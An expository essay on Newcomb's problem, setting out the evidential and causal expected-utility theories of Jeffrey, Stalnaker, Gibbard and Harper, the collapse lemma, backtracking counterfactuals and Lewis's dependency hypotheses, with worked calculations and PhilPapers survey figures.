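# Newcomb's Problem and Gibbard and Harper's Causal Decision Theory as Tests of Acausal Reasoning

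## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The agent chooses after someone who is very good at predicting people has acted on a forecast of that choice. Two rules of rational choice that usually agree then conflict. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the problem in a 1978 paper to separate two theories. The merit of an act depends on what it would cause, according to causal decision theory, or on what it indicates, according to evidential decision theory. The difference also matters outside the thought experiment, because people who think alike can face choices with the same structure even when they have no contact with each other.

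In Newcomb's problem, an agent has two boxes in front of her. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left it empty if he forecast two-boxing.

| | He forecast one-boxing | He forecast two-boxing |
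|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, the mathematician Martin David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Martin Gardner devoted his Mathematical Games column in Scientific American to it in July 1973. The column drew so many letters that Gardner asked Nozick to read them. Nozick's response filled most of a second column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in March 1974.

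### What the story fixes

Many of those letters looked for a way out of the story, and they show why its stipulations matter.

The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. Nothing she does now can change the contents, and no influence travels backwards in time. Several of Gardner's correspondents thought that if anyone could really build the set-up, we might have to reconsider whether causes can come after their effects. But an agent who believes that her choice affects the earlier prediction has an ordinary reason to take one box, since doing so would put the million there. The problem arises only for an agent who knows that taking one box would not put the million there.

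She also knows the payoffs, the rule the predictor follows and how reliable he is. She cannot avoid the choice by tossing a coin, because Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he foresees that she will let a random event decide. She may not cheat either, for example by using a device to scan the boxes first, as one reader of the column imagined, or by offering to sell a bystander the contents of whatever she is about to choose for $10,000, as another suggested.

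The problem also assumes that the agent cares only about money. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture on behalf of free will. He expected to lose the million but thought the gesture, "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty", was worth it. That preference is coherent, but a man who has it faces a different decision, because the four sums in the table leave out something he cares about. To simplify the arithmetic that follows, we also suppose that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the one before.

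Nozick described a predictor in whom the agent has enormous confidence and who has never, so far as she knows, been wrong about her, but he gave no success rate. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set it at 90 per cent so that they have a figure to calculate with. Nozick also had both boxes closed, and Schmidtz and Wright point out that the transparent box is a later convenience that doesn't change the problem's structure.

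### Acts, states and expected utility

Each row of the payoff table is an *act*, something the agent can choose to do. Each column is a *state*, a way the world may be that bears on the result. The states must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. An act and a state determine an *outcome*, which is recorded in the corresponding cell. The *utility* of an outcome is a number representing how much the agent wants it, and here we can use the dollar amount.

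A *credence* is a degree of belief, measured as a probability. The *conditional probability* of a state S given an act A is the credence in both together divided by the credence in the act:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

Roughly, it is how confident the agent should be of S on learning that she does A.

The *expected utility* of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. With two states the formula is

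EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × u(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × u(A and S₂).

Much of the quarrel over Newcomb's problem concerns how to read "if A". In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, as Schmidtz and Wright explain, each column has one probability, whichever row the agent picks. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, let the probability of a column vary from row to row by using the conditional probability of the state given the act. On Jeffrey's reading, with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the sums come out like this:

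- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Many of Gardner's readers worked out that the probability of a correct prediction must exceed 0.5005.

A predictor can be "right nine times in ten" overall even if a player's choice is no evidence about what is in the box. Gardner's readers favoured one box by about five to two, and Slate concluded that an ordinary person could be right about them more than 70 per cent of the time by forecasting one-boxing for everybody. That forecaster would put the million in the box for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so a player's choice would be no evidence about the contents. The predictor's *accuracy*, r, therefore has to mean the probability that the prediction is right given each choice,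 with the same value whether the agent takes one box or two.

One act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every state. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. The rule never to choose a dominated act is attractive partly because it requires no probabilities, so the agent can apply it whatever she believes about the predictor.

### When dominance misleads

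The rule can also lead to bad decisions, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that he will either pass or not, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. He concludes that he should not study.

The mistake is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose he values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10.

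| | He passes | He fails |
|---|---|---|
| He studies | 90 | −10 |
| He does not study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 10 in each column, so it dominates. But suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of passing if he studies and a 40 per cent chance if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, while not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40. The student compared the two rows one column at a time and forgot that studying would make him more likely to pass.

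Many of Gardner's correspondents thought that two-boxers make the same mistake. The conditional probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so the columns are no more independent of the rows than they were for the student. One can even make the dominance vanish by drawing the table differently, with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the two states:

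| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in every column, and the probability of each column is the same whichever row she picks. This suggests a rule of using dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise using expected utility with conditional probabilities.

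Nozick had formulated exactly that rule in his original paper and then rejected it. He argued, in a point repeated in Gardner's second column, that an act can change our estimate of whether a state obtains without influencing the state. He thought the absence of influence justifies using dominance. The redrawn table fails that standard because its states are whether the prediction is right or wrong, and once the prediction has been written down, the agent's own choice determines which.

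### Causing a state and being evidence of it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is some evidence that the coin favours heads, so it should raise one's credence that the next toss will land heads. But the first toss has no effect on the next one. The coin's bias connects them.

The student's studying is evidence that he will pass because it helps cause him to pass, so he can decide well by calculating with conditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there but does nothing to put it there. The encyclopedia calls one-boxing auspicious, meaning that it is a sign of a good result, and two-boxing efficacious, because it secures an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

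*Acausal reasoning* favours an act because of something the act is correlated with or logically tied to but does not cause. An agent who takes one box because people who do so nearly always find a million is reasoning acausally. A logical tie is stronger than a statistical correlation. For example, two working calculators given the same sum must give the same answer, although neither affects the other.

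Acausal reasoning is defined by the reason for an act, so the choice alone does not show whether someone has reasoned acausally. A one-boxer who believes in backward causation reasons causally, but from a premise the story rules out. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but they think there is reason to take only the opaque box if one cannot exclude some influence. Their reasoning is also causal, because it depends on whether the choice might affect the contents. Learning from a correlation does not require acausal reasoning either. Everyone can agree that an onlooker who sees the agent take only the opaque box should bet that it is full. The dispute is over whether the agent may treat the same correlation as a reason to take only that box.

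One-boxers argue that an agent should take only the opaque box, because an agent who does so will almost certainly get $1 million, while one who takes both boxes will almost certainly get $1,000.

Two-boxers argue that the agent's choice cannot change whether the million is in the box, and that in either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They conclude that she should take both.

### How people divide

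Nozick tried the problem on friends and students before he published it. He wrote in 1969 that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but "these people seem to divide almost evenly", with many on each side thinking the other side silly. The first 148 letters to Scientific American were less evenly divided. Gardner's second column reports that 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Another five recommended some form of cheating, 13 held the conditions to be impossible or inconsistent, and four maintained that such a predictor could not exist. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are not a representative sample.

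Two surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, give better figures for professional philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers they approached at 99 leading departments (47 per cent) took part in the 2009 survey. The 2009 answers come from PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, and the 2020 answers from its *Survey Results*.

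| "Accept or lean toward" | 2009 (931 people) | 2020 (1,071 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 39.03% |
| One box | 21.3% | 31.19% |
| Other | 47.4% | 30.81% |

The two columns of the table do not establish a trend, and PhilPapers warns against reading them as one. The 2020 survey went to a much broader group of philosophers, and the "other" row covers different responses in each year. In 2009 it included everyone who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, whereas the 2020 figures leave such people out. (The 2020 column adds up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse both answers.) Among respondents who chose exactly one of the two answers, two-boxers made up about 60 per cent in 2009 and 56 per cent in 2020, which is a lead in both surveys but far from a consensus.

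The lead is also measured only among people who felt able to answer. Of the 1,785 respondents in 2020, 714 skipped the question or said they were insufficiently familiar with it, more than for any other main question in the survey. Those who follow the debate seem to know how their colleagues answer. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers in 2009 to guess the results, the average guess was off by 20 per cent or more on many questions, but on Newcomb's problem it was within 1.2 per cent.

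## Gibbard and Harper's two kinds of expected utility

In Nozick's treatment of Newcomb's problem, an agent should follow dominance when her act has no influence on the states and maximise expected utility when it does. Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, thought that one rule was enough, as long as the agent weights the outcomes with the right probabilities. He wrote the letter on 21 May 1972, when he had only just discovered the problem. Gibbard and Harper developed his proposal into a theory.

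### Stalnaker's letter

Stalnaker's intuition was that only the dominating choice, taking both boxes, is rational, assuming no backwards causation. But expected utility calculated with conditional probabilities favours taking one box, and he thought using those probabilities was the mistake. Someone deliberating wants to compare what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did another, and the evidence her act provides does not settle that.

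He proposed to replace each conditional probability with the probability of a conditional, which is a statement of the form "if I did A, S would be the case". Writing that statement as A > S, he defined expected utility as

u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + ... + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ).

P(A > S) is easy to confuse with P(S | A). P(A > S) is the agent's credence, before she learns what she does, in a single statement about what would happen if she did A. That statement is true or false whether or not she ever finds out.

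In a 1968 article, Stalnaker had already worked out when such a statement is true. He used the idea of a *possible world*, a complete way that things could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule was that A > S is true if S is true in the nearest world in which A is true. The nearest such world is, roughly, the one that differs least from the actual world. To find out whether the match would have lit if someone had struck it, we imagine a world much like ours in which someone strikes it, and we see whether it lights.

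The letter opens with the observation that, for any possible act A, the numbers P(A > S) assigned to each statement S obey the laws of probability. The weights of the states therefore add up to 1, so the formula gives a true weighted average.

Stalnaker rejected the rival view, writing that when an act is evidence of something good but does nothing to bring it about, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. Someone who acts for that reason is changing the evidence while knowing that the facts will stay the same.

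Stalnaker still thought conditional probabilities were the right way to revise beliefs. An agent who has taken both boxes should bet that she will not get the million. If she had taken only one box, she should have bet that she would. Stalnaker saw no reason for her to regret taking both, because a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds without changing what was in the box.

### Utility and value

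Gibbard and Harper circulated an early version of their theory in 1976 as a Northwestern University discussion paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They published the finished paper under the same title in 1978, two years before Stalnaker's letter appeared in print.

Gibbard and Harper begin with the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each act he is considering, what would happen if he performed it. They call the answers *counterfactuals* and write them A □→ S, which means that if A were performed, S would be the case. The name is a little misleading, because the agent may go on to do A, and then the statement is not contrary to fact.

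Gibbard and Harper also need a measure of how good the possible results are. They use *desirability*, D, which attaches to outcomes so fully specified that no further detail is missing. In Newcomb's problem D can simply be the sum of money the agent walks away with. The two kinds of expected utility use the same desirabilities and differ in how they weight them:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(A and S)

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A and S)

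The sign Σ means computing the product for each state S and adding the results. Gibbard and Harper call U the *utility* of an act and V its *value*. V is Jeffrey's quantity, and U is Stalnaker's in new notation. Some writers use outcomes instead of states in these formulas, but this makes no difference. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* points out that "if I did A, S would be the case" is the same proposition as "if I did A, then A and S would be the case".

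English marks the difference between U and V with a change of verb. Fusco and Mandelkern (2024), in *Days 2-3*, a set of course notes on conditionals, contrast two questions that the agent might put to herself:

- What would happen if I were to take both boxes?
- What will happen if I take both boxes?

On Stalnaker's approach, the answer to the "would" question is that an agent would make more money if she took both boxes, while the answer to the "will" question is that she will make less if she takes both. She can believe both answers without contradiction, because the "would" question compares two acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed, while the answer to the "will" question also depends on what her act reveals about those contents.

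### The collapse lemma

U and V are more closely related than they look. Gibbard and Harper proved the connection from two principles about counterfactuals. Fusco sets out the principles and the proof in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*.

One principle is *modus ponens*. If A and A □→ S are both true, then S is true. Suppose the opaque box would be full if the agent took it alone, and she does take it alone. Then it is full.

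The other assumption is *conditional excluded middle*. For any act A and state S, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true, so there is always a fact about whether S would hold if A were done. This is a strong assumption when the act is tossing a fair coin, and David Lewis rejected it for that reason. Gibbard and Harper had their own reservations.

Together the principles imply that

if A is true, then S is true exactly when A □→ S is true.

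To see why, suppose that the agent does A. If A □→ S is true, modus ponens gives S. Conversely, suppose that S is true. By conditional excluded middle, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S holds. But if A □→ not-S held, modus ponens would give not-S, which contradicts the supposition. So A □→ S holds.

This means that once someone has performed an act, a counterfactual about that act is true exactly when its consequent is. If she did take both boxes, then "if she took both boxes, the million would be there" is true just in case the million is there. The result does not settle whether counterfactuals about the acts she did not perform are true.

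The lemma follows in three steps. Take the credence that S would hold if A were performed, conditional on A:

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A)

= P(S and A) / P(A)

= P(S | A).

The first and last lines follow from the definition of conditional probability. The middle line uses the result just derived, that whenever A is true, S and A □→ S are either both true or both false, so "(A □→ S) and A" has the same probability as "S and A". Fusco calls this the *collapse lemma*, because the probability of a counterfactual, given its antecedent, collapses into an ordinary conditional probability.

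With the lemma one can rewrite V so that it contains the same counterfactuals as U:

V(A) = Σ P(A □→ S | A) × D(A and S).

The only remaining difference between U and V is that V conditions on the act. The agent calculates U by weighting each outcome by her present credence that A would bring it about, and V by weighting it by the credence she would have in that same counterfactual if she learned that she was doing A.

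It follows that U and V agree whenever the counterfactuals are probabilistically independent of the act, that is, whenever P(A □→ S | A) = P(A □→ S). Suppose that in the earlier exam example, the student's decision to study is no sign of talent or of an easy exam, so it carries no information about how he would do with or without studying. Then both U and V are 80 for studying and 40 for not studying. U and V are at least close in most everyday decisions, which helps explain why decision theorists could use conditional probabilities for years without noticing a problem.

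When the act does carry information about the counterfactuals, U and V can differ. They may still be equal, because the differences between the weights can cancel out in the sum, and even when they are unequal they may rank the acts in the same order. In Newcomb's problem, they rank the acts in opposite orders.

Fusco adds that the proof needs less than Gibbard and Harper assumed. It requires only the result about true antecedents, which corresponds to a principle called strong centering. Roughly, this principle says that every possible world is nearer to itself than any other world is. One can therefore reject conditional excluded middle and still accept the lemma, but the weights in U are then no longer guaranteed to add up to 1. Fusco also proves a version of the lemma for Lewis's amended theory, in which the counterfactuals concern the chances of outcomes.

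### Newcomb's problem worked through

Suppose the predictor's accuracy r is 0.99. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 given that she takes both. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

For any accuracy r, the same sums are

V(one box) = $1,000,000 × r

V(two boxes) = $1,001,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000 × r = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r.

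The two are equal when 2,000,000 × r = 1,001,000, which gives r = 0.5005. This is the threshold that Gardner's readers found. An agent who maximises V takes one box if r is above it and both if r is below it. The threshold is so low because the extra $1,000 is tiny compared with the million, and even a slight correlation between the choice and the contents outweighs it.

To calculate U, we need the probability that the million would be there if she took one box, and the probability that it would be there if she took both. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out how Gibbard and Harper obtain them. They count a state S as causally independent of the choice between acts A and B when

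(A □→ S) is true exactly when (B □→ S) is true.

In other words, switching from A to B would make no difference to S. Let M be the state in which the million is in the opaque box. The predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose, so Gibbard and Harper take M to be causally independent of her choice.

Together with the earlier result, this makes both counterfactuals equivalent to M itself. When she takes one box, "if she took one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is there, and by causal independence "if she took both boxes, the million would be there" has the same truth value. When she takes both, the second counterfactual is true exactly when the million is there, and by causal independence the first has the same truth value.

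The table shows this for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, again with r = 0.99.

| What she does, and what is in the opaque box | Probability | "If she took one box, the million would be there" | "If she took both, the million would be there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | True | True |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | False | False |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | True | True |
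| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | False | False |

Her credence that the million would be there if she took one box is the total probability of the rows in which that counterfactual is true, which is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. Given that she does take one box, only the top two rows remain, and her credence in the counterfactual becomes 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. This equals P(M | one box), as the lemma requires. U and V differ here because U uses 0.5 and V uses 0.99. If she learned that she takes one box, she would learn a good deal about what is in the box, and therefore about what she would get from either choice.

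Write m for her credence that the million is there. Since both counterfactuals have probability m,

U(one box) = m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $0 = $1,000,000 × m

U(two boxes) = m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × m + $1,000.

Two-boxing has the higher utility by $1,000 whatever m is, so the agent doesn't need to know m to choose. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference either. If r were 1, one-boxing would have a value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a value of $1,000, but two-boxing would still have the higher utility by $1,000.

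The predictor's accuracy does affect the size of the utilities, because m depends on both that accuracy and what the agent expects herself to do. If she is 90 per cent confident that she will take one box, m is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and her utilities are $892,000 for one box and $893,000 for both. If she is only 10 per cent confident, m is 0.108 and the utilities are $108,000 and $109,000. The values stay at $990,000 and $11,000 in both cases. So an agent who has almost decided on one box has very good prospects as measured by U, but her U is still $1,000 higher for taking both.

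The argument does not depend on treating every dollar as equally desirable. In Dorst's presentation, the desirabilities of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 are 0, 10, 100 and 101, so the first thousand dollars matters much more to the agent than a thousand on top of a million. The threshold for V rises from 0.5005 to about 0.529. The advantage of two-boxing in U is no longer constant, but it is always positive. It is 10 if she is sure the box is empty, 1 if she is sure it is full, and between 1 and 10 if she is unsure.

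The lemma also limits how the theory can be repaired. One repair, similar to one Andy Egan argued for in 2007, has an agent evaluate each act with the beliefs about its effects that she would have once she had chosen it, since she will know more by then. But on learning that she had done A, she would revise her credence in A □→ S to P(A □→ S | A), which by the lemma is just P(S | A). Fusco concludes that, on Gibbard and Harper's assumptions, this revised causal theory recommends exactly the acts that maximise V. It would therefore recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who wants to keep two-boxing must either let the agent use the credences she has before she conditions on the act or change the account of counterfactuals.

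### When a correlation is partly causal

Stalnaker thought another advantage of his rule was that it can handle correlations that are only partly causal. The causal and non-causal parts may reinforce or oppose each other. They may even cancel out, so that an act the agent believes to have an effect is no evidence about that effect.

Stalnaker's example is a man deciding whether to smoke who is unsure why smoking and cancer go together. He gives equal credence to two explanations. The first is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. The second is that smoking does no harm, but people with a genetic disposition to cancer also tend to have a nervous temperament that inclines them to smoke. Stalnaker gave no figures, but invented ones show how the rule works.

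Suppose the man's probability of cancer is 20 per cent given that he smokes and 4 per cent given that he does not. Both explanations predict these figures, and on each he is as likely to smoke as not. His overall probability of cancer is therefore 12 per cent.

If smoking is a cause, his chance of cancer would be 20 per cent if he smoked and 4 per cent if he did not. If the genes are responsible, smoking makes no difference, and his chance would be 12 per cent either way. He averages over the two explanations:

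P(he smokes □→ cancer) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.16

P(he does not smoke □→ cancer) = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08.

In V, smoking counts as adding 16 percentage points to the probability of cancer. In U it adds 8, because he gives only half his credence to the explanation on which smoking does any harm. If cancer has a desirability of −100 and the pleasure of smoking is worth 10, the man who maximises V abstains and the man who maximises U smokes. (His ignorance is part of the story. Someone who knows that smoking causes cancer uses the figures of 20 and 4 per cent for both quantities, and abstains.)

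He can't use dominance reasoning, because he thinks that smoking may well affect whether he gets cancer, so he can't treat "cancer" and "no cancer" as states beyond his influence. He should weigh the correlation between smoking and cancer in proportion to how far he believes it is causal, rather than ignore it. The probabilities of the counterfactuals do this without a separate rule.

### Efficacy and welcome news

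In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Gibbard and Harper took V to measure an act's news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to perform it. They took U to measure how effective the act is in attaining the agent's goals, and they argued that U is the genuine expected utility, the quantity that a rational agent maximises.

V correctly measures how pleased a friend of the agent should be to learn what the agent chose, and two-boxers can accept this. But they deny that the agent should choose an act so that her friends hear good news.

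The mathematics does not settle whether they are right, because a one-boxer can accept the lemma and every sum above and still hold that an agent should maximise V. Stalnaker's letter gives her little reason to change her mind. He began with the conviction that two-boxing is rational and then found a principle that yields it, so that result is hardly further evidence. The ostrich remark restates the conviction in stronger language.

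The better case for U is that it combines Nozick's two principles into one. When no act has any influence on the states, P(A □→ S) is P(S), and the formula for U becomes Savage's, with one probability for each column of the table. A dominant act then always has the highest U. When the acts do influence the states, as the student's studying influences his result, the probabilities of the counterfactuals change from row to row, and a dominant act may not have the highest U. The theory is simpler because the agent doesn't have to decide beforehand which rule applies, but this will impress only someone who already agrees with Nozick that dominance should decide the choice when the acts don't influence the states.

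The definition of U does not contain the word "cause". Gallow observes that the earliest versions of causal decision theory relied on counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. Billy Dunaway and David Plunkett (2022), in their introduction to *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, a collection of essays on Gibbard's work, report that Gibbard stresses that the theory rests on a certain kind of counterfactual. U therefore measures efficacy only if the counterfactuals reflect causal influence. In Newcomb's problem, this depends on whether the last two columns of the table above match. Dorst denies that they do. He argues that if the predictor is reliable enough, the million would be there if the agent took one box but not if she took both. In that case, U is higher for taking one box.

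## Which counterfactuals the theory may use

Gibbard and Harper's theory recommends two boxes only if the prediction would have been the same whichever choice the agent made. Suppose that the predictor never errs, and that the agent has just taken both boxes and walked away with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear each of these remarks as true:

- "If I had taken one box, he would have predicted it, and I would have got $1,000,000."
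- "If I had taken one box, he would still have predicted two, and I would have got nothing."

The first remark is a *backtracking counterfactual*, one in which the past would have been different if the present act had been different. In the second, the past stays the same.

What U recommends depends on which reading supplies the probabilities. If M is again the state in which the million is in the opaque box, then

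U(one box) − U(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × [P(one box □→ M) − P(both boxes □→ M)] − $1,000.

One-boxing has the higher utility when the difference in the brackets exceeds 0.001, and Gibbard and Harper put that difference at exactly zero. Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper gave to the counterfactuals, and concluded that U does not adequately represent rational choice. Such a critic has to establish very little, because the recommendation changes once the agent thinks the million would be even slightly more likely to be there if she took one box.

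### Two ways to imagine a different choice

In 1979 David Lewis worked out the reading that holds the past fixed, and Kment summarises it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. To evaluate "if she had taken one box" when she in fact takes both, we keep history as it was until the choice or shortly before it. We then suppose a departure just large enough to make her take one box, and let events run on under the usual laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, the departure has to break one of them, and philosophers call it a small miracle. The predictor filled the box or left it empty before this departure, so its contents stay the same.

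Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended the backtracking reading and, with it, one-boxing. He granted that the contents do not depend causally on the act, but he thought another kind of dependence mattered at least as much. If the agent is certain that the prediction is right, the contents depend logically on her act. On this reading U is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. These are also the values of V for a perfect predictor, so U and V no longer conflict.

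A two-boxer can answer with Nozick's point about the redrawn payoff table, objecting that Horgan holds fixed whether the prediction is right, which the chooser controls, and varies the contents of the opaque box, which she does not control. The one-boxer will reply that she is certain the prediction is right, so she has no reason to consider worlds where it is wrong.

Dorst bases the backtracking answer on the predictor's reliability. He asks how the agent could be 99 per cent sure that the prediction was right if she thought it was wrong in many of the nearby worlds where she faces this choice, since for all she knows she is in one of them. So he takes the predictor to be right in all the nearby worlds, including the nearest one where she chooses differently.

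However, Lewis's rule does not require all nearby worlds to be alike, because only the nearest one matters. The agent can believe that the prediction is correct in nearly all the worlds that might be actual. She can also believe that it is wrong in the nearest world where she chooses differently, because that world shares the actual past until the last moment. Dorst's argument works only if a correct prediction matters more than a shared past in determining how near a world is, and Lewis denies that.

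### Grounds for holding the past fixed

Two-boxers could be accused of picking the reading that gives them the answer they want. Gallow openly says that causal decision theorists need the second remark and not the first because they want their theory to recommend two boxes. As a reason to accept that reading, this would be circular. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) argues in the opposite direction. It defends one-boxing and takes its success to vindicate people who hold that God's knowledge depends counterfactually on what we later do.

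Ordinary speech gives some independent evidence, but it is mixed. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This is a natural thing to say, and it is a backtracking counterfactual.

An example from Kment, adapted from Dorothy Edgington, supports the other side. You decline to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins an indeterministic draw. It seems true that if you had bought the ticket, you would have won, which presupposes that 17 would still have come up. But if the company had used a second, identical machine, 17 might not have won. We seem to hold the result of the draw fixed when the supposed change has no influence on it, and to let it vary when the change does. Since the example involves no predictor,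 a two-boxer can use it without assuming anything about Newcomb's problem.

A general rule for counterfactuals need not favour two-boxing. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, suggests that we "rewind" the universe to a time when the supposed event had a reasonable probability, then ask how probable the consequent is given that event. If the agent could easily have chosen either option after the prediction, we rewind to a time when the box is already full or empty. If her character had settled her choice long before, we may have to rewind past the prediction, and then the contents are no longer fixed.

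Gibbard and Harper could also stipulate that their conditional does not backtrack, instead of arguing that this is its ordinary English meaning. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows this, but they would then have to explain why a rational agent should care about a conditional with that meaning. The natural explanation is that she should ignore whatever she cannot influence, which a one-boxer denies. So a two-boxer can defend the non-backtracking reading as ordinary English without assuming that two-boxing is right, but she cannot show in the same way that agents should use it to make decisions.

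John Martin Fischer tried to avoid the issue by arguing that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) calls the argument ingenious but maintains that it fails.

### The coin that nobody tosses

Even with the past held fixed, some counterfactual questions seem to have no true answer. For example, Lewis thought that when a fair coin is never tossed, it is false that it would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails.

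Gallow uses a bet to show why this is a problem for U. You can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads, so if you buy it you will lose either $99 or $100. Suppose you know that neither "If I bought the bet, I would lose $99" nor "If I bought the bet, I would lose $100" is true. Both then have probability zero, so the U of buying the bet is zero, the same as the U of refusing it, and the theory permits you to buy it despite a certain loss of at least $99.

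Lewis repaired the theory by putting chances into the counterfactuals. If someone tossed the coin, the *chance* of heads would be one half. That statement can be true even when there is no fact about which side would land up. The bet now has an expected result of 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, so you should refuse it.

Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, offers another way to get the probability of one half. He equates the probability of a counterfactual with the credence one expects an ideal expert to have in its consequent, given its antecedent. The expert reasons faultlessly and knows as much as anyone could know at the time. Even such an expert would have a credence of one half in heads.

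A separate difficulty is that the theory's verdict can depend on how the agent describes the states. *An argument against some causal decision theories* imagines someone who likes walking only in dry weather. It is raining, and he is 80 per cent sure he will stay in. He assigns 5 to a dry walk, −5 to a wet one, and at most 1 to staying in. Now he adds to the "no rain" state the alternative "or I walk if and only if I do not actually walk". The addition is a contradiction about the actual world, so it changes nothing there. But if he in fact stays in, the addition would be true in the nearest world where he walks. The probability that the expanded state would hold if he walked is therefore at least 0.8, and U(walk) is at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3. This is more than the value of staying in, so under the theory he should walk in the rain. One could forbid such descriptions, but a formula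 unaffected by them would be better.

### Formulas without probabilities of counterfactuals

Brian Skyrms and Lewis each proposed a formula in which the agent first divides the possibilities by what her act cannot influence. In Lewis's version each possibility K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a maximally specific proposition about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. The utility of an act is

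U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K).

The agent works out the evidential value of the act within each hypothesis K, then averages these values using her unconditional credence in each hypothesis. This removes misleading evidence because K *screens off* the act, meaning that given K, the act is no further evidence about anything she can't influence.

In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the million is there whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does. If her credence in the first is m, the calculation is the same as before, and taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one.

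Stalnaker's smoker shows why the hypotheses must be so specific. "The genes are responsible, not the smoking" is too coarse, because smoking would still be evidence that he has the genes. Suppose that on this explanation half the population has them, and that carriers have a 24 per cent chance of cancer and everyone else has none. This fits the earlier overall figure of 12 per cent. With cancer at −100 and the pleasure of smoking at 10, the sums are:

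| Hypothesis | Credence | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | 0.50 | −10 | −4 |
| Genes do, and he has them | 0.25 | −14 | −24 |
| Genes do, and he lacks them | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| U | | −6 | −8 |

The agent smokes, as he did on Gibbard and Harper's formula. If he had not separated the two genetic hypotheses, the correlation would have affected the calculation again, and smoking would have scored −10 and abstaining −4.

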